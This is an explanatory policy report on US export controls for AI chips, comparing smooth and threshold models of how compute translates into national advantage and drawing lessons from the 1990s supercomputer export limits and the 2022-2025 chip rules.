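# AI chip export control strategy when returns to computing power are smooth or have a threshold

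## What do chip export controls restrict, and what are the threshold and smooth models?

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the processors that companies use in data centres to build and run AI systems. Nvidia and AMD design most of them. Since October 2022, American firms have needed government permission to ship the most powerful of these chips to Chinese buyers, and successive administrations have widened and loosened the rules. The controls are meant to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and in 2022 officials set the aim of keeping as large a lead as possible.

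Analysts disagree about how much a large lead matters. Some expect the benefits of AI to grow steadily with computing power, so that a bigger lead is always somewhat better. Others expect that AI will at some point become decisive in war or economic competition. If so, a lead of a few months could determine the outcome or make no difference, depending on when it occurs.

### Licences and the agency that grants them

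An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular foreign buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, oversees exports of American goods with both civilian and military uses. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS lists the items it controls, decides which destinations and buyers require a licence, reviews applications and punishes violations. In February 2026, according to BIS's *News and Updates*, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over illegal shipments to China. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the statute allows.

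The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can approve exports of chips that require a licence, and its decision depends largely on how it reviews applications. It may apply a "presumption of denial", which means it starts from refusal, or review applications "case by case", weighing each on its merits. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions on supply, security and testing. To be eligible for case-by-case review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, and memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between the processor and its memory.

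AI chips are used for training, the long computation that produces a model from data, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training depends mostly on processing power, while inference often depends more on memory bandwidth. Most advanced chips can do both, so controls on chips limit how many AI systems a country can build and how widely it can use them.

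### Why chips and not data, talent or algorithms

A government could in principle restrict other ingredients of AI besides chips, such as algorithms and data, but these spread easily. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes how algorithms spread when researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct each other's methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release. Data also leaks, because a company can train its own model on the outputs of a rival's model, which is called distillation.

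Advanced chips are physical objects with few makers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that they suit export control because they are rare and expensive, they go out of date too fast for stockpiling to work well, and the main producing countries already take part in the American controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares chips to uranium, which states controlled to try to govern nuclear weapons.

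The comparison makes the chip controls look somewhat more effective than they are. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. The dies gave China roughly as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100s, far more than smugglers had brought in. The controls also give Chinese firms a reason to build their own supply chain and to find methods that need fewer chips.

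The US government has also tried to control trained models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that a framework of January 2025 placed the weights of the most advanced closed models (the numbers that make up a trained model) under export control for the first time. The Trump administration never enforced it. In 2026 a government letter went further, requiring a licence before Anthropic could transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted those restrictions on 30 June. Chips remain the input that the United States controls most persistently.

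### From chips to national power

Three conversions link the number of chips China can buy to the balance of power, and each can turn out differently from what one would expect from the chip count alone. Arguments about export controls often skip these conversions.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, counted in operations or in chips weighted by performance. The weighting matters a lot. RAND estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, with more electricity and harder engineering. Chinese companies can also use chips without owning them by renting capacity in third countries, which is why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a further rule in November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop buyers getting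 round the chip restrictions through foreign data centres.

More compute, better algorithms and better data all improve AI models. Researchers multiply the amount of compute by the efficiency of the software that uses it to get "effective compute". If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

Measured progress at this step looks fairly smooth. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the best score on Epoch's capability index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. Because compute multiplies each year while the score rises by a fixed amount, the relationship looks logarithmic. But non-reasoning models had gained only 6 points a year, so one change of method more than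 doubled the rate of improvement, and the index's points have no natural unit.

A jump could still come here through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. If these copies together sped up research only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Whether the process sustains itself depends on how much software progress each increase in research effort produces. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that the process accelerates if this return is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1, and that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Some of the largest software gains also appear only at large training scales, so a shortage of compute could slow the process.

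The argument that national power grows smoothly with AI capability rests on the number of AI workers a country can run. RAND likens AI systems to virtual employees. A country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many, in drug discovery, logistics or AI research, and the benefit compounds through its economy. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise call chips a currency of economic power.

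The same paper also presents the case for a jump. AI might produce a "superweapon", such as a cyberweapon able to destroy a rival's infrastructure in a single attack, or sensors that reveal where its nuclear submarines are. This would shift the balance of power suddenly, even if AI capability had risen fairly evenly until then. A jump could also be economic. Another RAND report develops the idea of a "decisive economic advantage", where the returns from an early lead in AI extend that lead until rivals can no longer catch up.

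In the threshold model, the jump can occur between compute and AI capability or between capability and power. Either way, extra compute brings little advantage until some point and a great deal at that point. But the location of the jump affects the chance of a warning, because tests of AI models should detect a jump in capability but might miss a jump in the power that capability brings.

### The two models

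Let *E* be a country's effective compute and *A* the national advantage it draws from AI. In the smooth model each doubling of compute adds a similar amount:

*A* = *a* × log₂(*E*)

where *a* is the worth of one doubling. With *E* on a scale that marks off equal doublings, the curve is a straight line. On an ordinary scale it climbs steeply and then flattens, because each further step costs twice as much compute as the one before. If *R* is the compute ratio, US compute divided by the compute available to Chinese firms, and both sides use equally good software, then the American advantage over China is *a* × log₂(*R*). A ratio of 10 is worth 3.3 doublings, a ratio of 5 is worth 2.3, and a ratio of 2 is worth one.

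The logarithm is a simplification. The virtual employees RAND describes increase in direct proportion to compute, which would make a large ratio worth more than this formula gives it. That version also has no jump, so it belongs with the smooth model.

In the threshold model, let *K* be capability and *K*\* the decisive threshold, the level that would give whoever reaches it, or reaches it first, a large and lasting advantage:

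*A* = 0 if *K* is below *K*\*, and *A* = *J* if *K* is at or above *K*\*

Here *J* is the size of the jump at *K*\*, and the curve is flat on either side of it. The phrase "or reaches it first" matters because it separates two cases. If reaching the level is enough, the follower also gets *J* when it arrives, and the leader loses its advantage over it. If only the first arrival counts, because the leader uses its head start to shut the others out, the advantage lasts.

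These are pure cases, and one can believe in a slope with a stair somewhere along it, as Hendrycks and colleagues seem to.

The regulations often use the word "threshold", but nearly always in a different sense from the threshold model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses "performance thresholds" for the figures that define which chips are restricted. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November rule, explains that suppliers need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre giving Chinese-headquartered firms more than a "threshold" of 12,000,000 in total TPP. That is about 570 chips rated at the 21,000 limit in January's rule. These figures are hardware limits at which a licensing requirement or review policy changes, and they don't imply that AI becomes decisive at that point.

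### How a compute ratio becomes a time lag

A ratio of 10 to 1 is hard to picture, so people usually translate it into time: how many months pass before the follower reaches the level the leader has now? Suppose both sides' effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year. The leader has *L* today and the follower has *F*, so the ratio *R* is *L*/*F*. After *t* years the follower has *F* × *g*ᵗ, and it draws level with the leader's present position when

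*F* × *g*ᵗ = *L*, so *g*ᵗ = *R*, and therefore *t* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

If *g* is 10, for illustration, a ratio of 10 gives a lag of 12 months. Halving the ratio to 5 shortens the lag by less than half, to 8.4 months, and a ratio of 2 gives a lag of 3.6 months.

A *g* of 10 is at the low end of the range implied by Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch's best guess is that software progress alone multiplies effective compute by about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, that gives a *g* of 50, with a range from 10 to 250. There are still reasons to stay near 10. Epoch observed early in 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Total compute is also growing more slowly, because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. With tenfold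 software progress, that would make *g* about 25.

| Compute ratio | Lag if *g* = 10 | Lag if *g* = 25 | Lag if *g* = 50 | Lag if *g* = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 months | 8.6 months | 7.1 months | 5.0 months |
| 5 | 8.4 months | 6.0 months | 4.9 months | 3.5 months |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 2.6 months | 2.1 months | 1.5 months |

Some would put *g* higher still. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how fast the cost of matching an existing capability falls, which is arguably the right quantity for a follower. One commenter thought the estimate was too high but agreed that the often-used figure of 3 was too low.

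Measured lags are similar. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range from four to 14. More recently, it estimated that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The seven-month average is weak confirmation, because different combinations of the ratio and *g* produce it. A ratio of 10, roughly what RAND estimated in 2025, gives seven months when *g* is 50, but so does a ratio of 5 when *g* is 16.

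The formula also depends on assumptions that are only roughly true, such as equal growth in American and Chinese effective compute. If American effective compute grew 60-fold a year and Chinese 40-fold, a ratio of 10 would become 22.5 after two years, and the lag would grow from 7.5 months to about ten. Epoch AI sees reasons the lag could grow or shrink. American companies are building enormous data centres and can run more AI to speed up their own research, while Chinese companies may smuggle chips, rent them, or eventually make enough of their own.

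Shared algorithms can also affect the lag. If both sides benefit equally from a discovery, as Epoch points out, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. Distillation helps the follower more, and Epoch tentatively guesses that it narrows such a gap several times over. If it narrowed the gap by a factor of three, a ratio of 10 would act like 3.3, and the lag at a *g* of 50 would drop from seven months to under four. Other discoveries favour the side with more compute. In one experiment the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small training scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale 30 times larger. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to copy a method. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

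A country's total compute doesn't show how much it can put into a single training run, and treating the two as interchangeable is the assumption most likely to mislead. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their leading models, so a country with a tenth of the total can still match a rival's best model if it concentrates what it has. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues on these grounds that the decisive factor is whether China can centralise enough compute, which aggregate chip counts don't measure. The lag between the two countries' best models may therefore be much shorter than the ratio of their total compute implies, while the gap in how many copies each can run stays the same.

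### What a month of lead is worth

The derivation of the lag does not use *a*, *J* or *K*\*. People who believe in the smooth model and people who believe in a decisive threshold can therefore agree on the ratio, the growth rate and the number of months, but they disagree about how valuable those months are.

In the smooth model, every month of the lag is worth the same. Since *R* equals *g*ᵗ, the American advantage of *a* × log₂(*R*) equals *a* × *t* × log₂(*g*), which is proportional to the lag. In the threshold model, a lead has value only after the leader crosses *K*\* and before the follower does, so a twelve-month lead that begins and ends below *K*\* has no value.

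Writers can therefore look at much the same lead and reach opposite conclusions. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that AI adds 1 to 5% to annual economic growth by 2030, and argues that the technology would then spread everywhere long before the difference in growth became decisive. In that world, the speed of adoption matters most. But adoption needs chips for inference, so it is harder to separate from chip supply than the post suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers an American lead of one to two years against a China that is ahead in putting AI into robots and drones. If American models reached superintelligence while China's were still approaching it, China's lead in robots and drones would matter less.

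If a policy change halves the compute ratio from 10 to 5, it shortens the United States' lead by 3.6 months when *g* is 10. In the smooth model, the United States loses one doubling out of 3.3, or 30% of its advantage, whenever the change happens. In the threshold model, if reaching *K*\* is enough, the United States is the only country above the threshold for 8.4 months instead of 12, and the change makes no difference at any other time. If only the first arrival counts, the change has no effect as long as the United States can make its advantage permanent within 8.4 months, but if that takes ten months, it loses the permanent advantage it would otherwise have secured.

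## What happened when supercomputer controls were set by looking for a threshold?

In the 1990s the United States looked for a threshold in computing power on which to base its export limits for supercomputers. It worried that China, Russia and others would use American machines to develop weapons. The government asked researchers how much computing power the important military uses needed, so that it could set the limit below that level. By 1999 it had concluded that there was no clear threshold, and it kept raising the limits based on what it could still control.

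### The Stanford method

Officials rated computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. They calculated this figure from the hardware using a formula, so it described a machine's theoretical top speed rather than how fast it ran any particular program. In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed to treat anything above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. Ordinary workstations soon exceeded that limit, and in 1994 it rose to 1,500. The next year the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned a Stanford University study to find a better basis for the limit.

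Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, started from three premises behind the controls: some problems of great importance to national security require powerful computers, some countries of concern can put such computers to use, and the computers have features that make control possible. The policy has no justification if either of the first two is false, and it cannot be carried out if the third is false.

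The premises yield a range for the limit. Let *U* be the performance of the best computer that a country of concern can get regardless of the rules, either because it builds the machine itself or because the machine is too common to control. Let *N* be the performance needed by the least demanding important use that still lies above *U*. A hardware limit *H* is then defensible only if

*U* ≤ *H* < *N*

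A limit below *U* covers computers that the government can't control, but if the limit is *N* or higher, the government allows a use that it could have denied. If no important use remains above *U*, the range is empty and there is no longer a case for controls.

To estimate *U*, Goodman and colleagues looked at each model's price, size, sales channels and number of units sold, and at how easily a buyer could upgrade it. They assumed that a model became uncontrollable two years after it went on sale. To estimate *N*, they interviewed engineers and used Defense Department data on about 600 research, design and testing uses. Many uses required a minimum computing power because they had a deadline. If codebreakers need a key within 24 hours, for example, a computer that takes much longer is of little use to them.

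For 1995 the researchers put *U* at about 4,200 MTOPS, and they forecast 4,800 for 1996, 7,600 for 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. Many of the military uses needed less than 1,000 and were already beyond control. Above *U*, one group of research uses, including the development of acoustic sensors, began at around 7,000, and a group of battlefield uses began at around 10,000. A limit between 4,200 and 7,000 was therefore defensible in 1995, but by their forecast the research uses would be beyond control within about two years. Better algorithms also lower the computing power a task needs, so the researchers wanted the government to repeat the exercise at least once a year.

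Each of these uses has its own threshold. If use *i* requires computing power *mᵢ* and is worth *wᵢ* to the country that acquires it, the total advantage from computing power *E* is the sum of *wᵢ* over all uses with *mᵢ* ≤ *E*. With hundreds of small steps at different levels of computing power, the total rises almost smoothly. It jumps only if many uses require about the same performance or if one is worth far more than the rest. The Stanford researchers found some bunching in the requirements but had no measure of what each use was worth. They doubted that the uses they had examined justified controls as well as nuclear weapons, codebreaking and anti-submarine warfare had during the Cold War.

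Three years later, a follow-up study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), found the controls still viable but much weaker. There were many military uses, but it had become hard to name any that were extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue effectively, and that withholding controllable computers could severely delay.

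### "No definitive line"

The government had meanwhile sorted countries into four tiers, with China and Russia in the third. From January 1996, sales to that tier needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian ones. In July 1999 the Clinton administration raised these limits to 6,500 and 12,300. The White House fact sheet *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) explained that the national security agencies had found "no definitive line" separating levels of computing power by their military usefulness, and that computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less were too widely available to control.

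John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, explained the reasoning to reporters in the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999). He said American engineers had designed the stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100 MTOPS machine, and laptops were about to reach 2,000. A country without a powerful computer could often do the same work on a weaker one, because "smaller machines just work longer". Hamre made an exception for nuclear simulation, where power made a big difference, and said the Pentagon still wanted to watch over machines that manufacturers built one or five of a year.

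The argument that a slower computer can do the same work by running longer is strong for design work, where a slow answer is still useful. It is weaker for uses with a deadline, such as defending a ship against a missile. Goodman and colleagues had found that many of these uses also needed a computer small enough to carry on board. So the agencies' finding rules out a single threshold for all military uses, but some individual uses still had fairly sharp requirements.

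The limits then rose quickly. The table shows them next to a list of military uses that McLoughlin and Fergusson took from the two Stanford studies for their 2006 report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*.

| Announced | Limit for military buyers in China's tier (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Listed uses that the civilian limit had now passed |
|---|---|---|---|
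| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 | Strike aircraft design (4,000 to 6,000) |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 | Modelling the sea bottom for submarine design (8,000 to 9,000) |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | Modelling turbulence around aircraft (15,500 to 17,500) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Nuclear blast simulation (10,457 to 21,125); weather forecasting (20,000 to 22,000); templates for automatic target recognition (24,000 and up) |
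| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Three-dimensional modelling for nuclear weapons (46,000 to 76,000) |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Processing signals from several lines of towed sonar (120,000 and up) |

In a little over six years the civilian limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 16 months, and it ended above every figure on the list. Those figures are rough, because they mostly record the computers Americans used, and a weaker machine might have been enough. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the story that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS.

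From 1999 the need for computing power, *N*, had little influence on the limit. Officials looked at what manufacturers were about to sell and set *H* just above it. The August 2000 limit of 28,000 came from a forecast that eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 would be common by early 2001, and the White House described that limit as enforceable for only "the next six months". Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, later used the term "sliding scale" for the practice of letting limits rise while staying a couple of generations ahead. The increases never became automatic. Industry wanted the government to tie the limit to an index, such as the speed of the fastest American computer, but Hamre said the security agencies had insisted on human judgement at each step.

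### The criticism from Congress

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, objected that the government had never said what it was trying to protect. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a review of the 1996 limits, criticized both ends of the Stanford study's range. Goodman and colleagues had given no empirical evidence that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, and the number of units at which tracking became difficult could be anything from 200 to several thousand. They had also described only American uses of computers, although their task included assessing what countries of concern could do with them. The study's lead author replied that the government did not collect the data. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when their own study put everything below 4,000 beyond control.

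GAO's companion report *Export Controls* (1998), on security risks and foreign supply, found that the government had studied how other countries might use the computers for nuclear weapons, but not for other purposes. The Energy Department expected China's nuclear weapons program to gain the most, especially under a nuclear test ban, because simulation would have to replace some testing. The Commerce Department responded that many military tasks ran well enough on computers whose export couldn't be controlled, and that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. GAO pointed out that the Defense Department's own list of critical technologies described high-performance computing as important to modern warfare. The Defense Department said it had considered the risks in 1995, but it gave GAO no new documents to show how.

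A House select committee under Representative Christopher Cox also investigated the transfer of technology to China, and released its public report in May 1999, five weeks before the White House raised the limits. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the committee found that Chinese buyers were getting around the controls and linking weaker computers together, and that American officials could not check where the machines had gone. It recommended that the intelligence agencies assess the threat from computer exports to China every year, the kind of assessment GAO had found missing. The administration replied that it was already reviewing the security uses of computers and had negotiated site visits with China in 1998, but that inspecting every site would be wasteful.

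GAO repeated its complaint in testimony to the Senate. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000) noted that the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable" were not defined in law or regulation. It also pointed out that the President's own report on the 1999 change admitted that the new range included militarily significant uses, such as advanced aircraft design and anti-submarine sensors. According to the report, the government would have needed to control these uses if the computers had not been so common.

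The administration had a good answer to this, because under the Stanford method the military value of an uncontrollable machine makes no difference to where the limit should go. The weak point was the evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. GAO had found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market, and that China and Russia could not buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was called until 2002, countered that the 1995 study had correctly predicted that such machines would be widely available by 1997. These claims could both be true, since American products were spreading through resellers and second-hand dealers.

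The search for a line was also less thorough than the phrase "no definitive line" suggests. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) compared the President's August 2000 report with the second Stanford study and found that the report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses that ran on computers up to the new limit. Nobody had ranked those uses by how much they would help a particular country, so the government would not have known if one was worth far more than the others.

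### How clusters defeated the measure

While officials were debating the limits, engineers made them easy to avoid by building clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that share the work on one problem. GAO reported that by 2000 people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that China and India had the expertise to build clusters, although running one was harder than assembling it.

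A gap in the rules made this almost inevitable. Johnson testified that in early 2000 American companies could sell civilian buyers in China individual processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS without a licence. Six processors at that limit add up to roughly 21,000 MTOPS, more than the 20,000 allowed for a finished computer.

MTOPS was also a poor guide to single machines, because it left out how fast data moved through the computer and how long the processor waited for its memory. GAO, CSIS and the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, all called for an end to it in 2000 and 2001. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the computer controls because there was no meaningful standard, but a 1997 defence law required him to keep them. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, adopted a replacement called adjusted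 peak performance. It is a weighted count, in trillions per second, of additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. The new unit suited newer machines better but did not address clusters. American regulations still require the figure in licence applications for computers going to certain countries, according to a copy kept by CustomsMobile and checked in August 2026.

### What carries over to AI chips

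Today's controls handle clusters better than those of the 1990s, when the government restricted finished computers but allowed the export of most processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes rules that cover advanced chips as well as supercomputing capacity, so a buyer can't escape them by purchasing the parts separately. Buyers can still cluster weaker chips, such as Huawei's, but they need far more of them. BIS has also moved away from a single number by testing memory bandwidth as well as processing performance in its January 2026 policy, which addresses one of the main complaints about MTOPS.

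Setting a limit by need has become harder. The Stanford researchers could ask engineers how much computing a task took because Americans had already done it. Nobody has crossed a decisive threshold in AI, so no engineers can report how much compute it takes. The required compute would also fall quickly. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year. Suppose that *N*, now measured in total compute, starts at 100 times *U*, that China's uncontrolled supply doubles every year, and that Chinese firms get the same software. The gap would then shrink 20-fold a year and close in about 18 months.

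The old experience is least useful for understanding the supply of chips. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, explained why ordinary processors were hard to control. Companies made them in runs of 100,000 or more, many countries outside the control regime sold them, and tens or hundreds fitted in a suitcase. Custom parts were easier to control because manufacturers made fewer of them and buyers could not easily find substitutes.

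AI chips are hard to control in some ways and easier in others. They are small and sold in very large numbers, which makes them easier to smuggle. But they go mainly into data centres rather than laptops, and the most advanced ones come from very few factories. A government that can supervise those factories has a kind of control it never had over personal computers. It still has to know who each factory's real customer is, as Huawei's use of a proxy at TSMC showed.

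## How did US policy come to seek as large a lead as possible?

In September 2022 the Biden administration stopped trying to stay just a couple of generations ahead of China in advanced chips and began seeking as large a lead as possible. Officials argued that these chips strengthen many military technologies at once, and that China passes civilian technology on to its armed forces. They named many military uses but did not identify a level of AI capability at which a lead would become decisive. Although the administration had promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies, by January 2025 the controls had spread to memory, more chipmaking tools and sales to most of the world.

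### Sullivan's speech of September 2022

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced the change on 16 September 2022 in a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group that studies technology competition. According to the White House's text of the speech, the United States had previously sought only a "relative" advantage in key technologies, an approach Sullivan called a "sliding scale". He said that this no longer suited the strategic environment and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

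The sliding scale has a target. If *P* is the performance of the best American chip and *h* is the gain from one generation to the next, staying *n* generations ahead puts the hardware limit at

*H* = *P* / *h*ⁿ

If each generation doubles performance, a policy of staying two generations ahead allows exports of chips with up to a quarter of the best chip's performance. The limit rises as the best chip improves, so the gap stays at four to one. Under a fixed limit, the gap doubles with every generation. "As large as possible" sets neither a limit nor a gap, so officials know to widen the lead but not when it is large enough.

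Sullivan's reason was that computing, biotechnology and clean energy are "force multipliers" that make other technologies more powerful. He guessed that 80% of America's success would depend on what it did in 20% of technologies. He also thought export controls could do more than keep the US ahead, by harming an adversary and wearing down its forces over time. As evidence, he said the restrictions on Russia that year had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment.

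### How other officials explained it

Two weeks later Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, said the United States had to "extend absolute advantage". In *Global China* (2022), the transcript of a Brookings event, he also explained how the administration chose what to restrict. It looked for technologies that China would need a long time and deep engineering expertise to reproduce. He saw no sense in restricting something that China could copy overnight or that a foreign company would sell in place of an American one. These criteria concern whether a control would work, which the Stanford researchers also considered when they estimated which computers were beyond control. The criteria don't measure how dangerous the technology is.

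Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who ran BIS, described a more modest aim. "We're now just trying to keep ahead," he said in *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), an interview at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank. A one-month lead would meet that aim. But when an audience member asked whether the chip limits would rise as the best chips of the time became ordinary, Estevez replied that the administration had a floor and expected to keep it. Keeping the limits fixed would widen the gap every year, so the policy he described was closer to Sullivan's aim than to just keeping ahead.

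The fullest explanation came from Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official who by then was a lawyer for many of the affected companies. In *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022), he said the speech had changed what national security meant in export control. Since the 1990s the United States and its allies had mostly controlled items with an identifiable link to weapons, such as electronics hardened against radiation. In 2018 Congress told the agencies to look beyond such items for "emerging and foundational" technologies, but neither the Trump nor the Biden administration had said what the new controls were for. In *Kevin Wolf Testimony*, Wolf cites his September 2021 argument that effective controls needed a coherent statement of their objectives.

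Wolf described the new controls as covering items several steps removed from weapons. Modern weapons depend on advanced computing, which requires advanced chips, and making those chips requires special tools and skilled people to run them. He acknowledged that most uses of the newly restricted items were commercial and that companies had not modified the items for military purposes. The further an item is from the weapon, the more civilian users it has and the looser its connection to any particular weapon. Wolf nevertheless found nothing in the rule to suggest a purely economic motive.

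### The rules of October 2022 to January 2025

BIS turned the new aim into four rounds of rules. The table gives the limits on chips in total processing performance (TPP).

| Date | Main hardware limit or quota | What it closed off | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 together with a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second | The best AI chips, and tools for making advanced chips | Weapons development, military decision-making, surveillance |
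| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with a high performance density | Chips with slowed connections; sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad | The same uses, with more on large AI models |
| December 2024 | Memory bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre | High-bandwidth memory, more tools, 140 more companies | Advanced weapons, and AI with military uses |
| January 2025 | About 790 million TPP per country up to 2027, for most countries | Very large data centres outside the United States and 18 allies | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, surveillance; keeping the most advanced AI among allies |

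The first limit, set in October 2022, covered processing power and connection speed, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached the threshold for both. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* gives the processing threshold as 300 trillion operations per second, which at 16 bits each comes to a TPP of 4,800. BIS included connection speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. This avoided restricting powerful chips that work alone, such as those in game consoles.

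Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of the previous two years, had a TPP of 4,992, so BIS had set its limit just below the performance of a chip already on the market. In 2000, by contrast, the government had set its limit for computers just above the performance of those manufacturers were about to sell. The government did not work out how much computing power a dangerous use required in either case. Estevez listed sensors, precision-guided weapons, aircraft that evade radar, and AI for suppressing China's own population, but he did not say how much computing power any of them needed.

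The rule also covered earlier stages of the supply chain. BIS restricted tools for making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below (the industry labels generations of chip manufacturing this way). It also restricted American components that Chinese firms could use to build such tools themselves, and barred American citizens and residents from helping advanced Chinese factories. BIS used the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology or software, to stop TSMC and other foreign manufacturers from making high-end chips for Chinese designers.

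The restrictions on tools show most clearly that the aim had changed. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel, a gap that would have been ample under the old policy. CSIS concluded that the administration was trying to shut down that production line and push China's technology below its existing level.

There was also a practical reason for such broad controls. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but according to CSIS, the centres bought them through shell companies and used them to keep building leading supercomputers. If the government can't tell which civilian buyers are fronts for the military, it can keep chips from the military only by blocking sales to everyone in China. That argument holds whether returns to compute are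 smooth or have a threshold.

Nvidia adapted to the first rule within weeks by selling China the A800, and later the H800, which had slower connections than the A100 and H100 but the same processing power. The H800's total processing performance (TPP) was about 15,800, more than three times the rule's limit, but the chip was legal because the rule covered only chips that exceeded both the processing limit and the connection speed limit. As a result, the fixed limit did not restrict the processing power of the chips China could buy in the rule's first year, which ended in October 2023.

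BIS responded by dropping the connection speed criterion, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, so that manufacturers could not split a powerful chip into several smaller ones just below the TPP limit. The new rule also covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. CSIS had warned a year earlier that Chinese cloud companies could buy chips for data centres in countries such as India and smuggle some of them to China.

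Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of just under 2,400 but very fast memory, which made it weak for training and strong for inference. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo describes how officials realised once again that a chip within their limits was more useful than they had intended. The December 2024 rules still allowed the H20 but restricted separate sales of high-bandwidth memory (the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor), which Chinese companies needed for their own processors. The rules also expanded the controls on foreign-made goods. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, count the two December rules among four far-reaching updates in the administration's final months.

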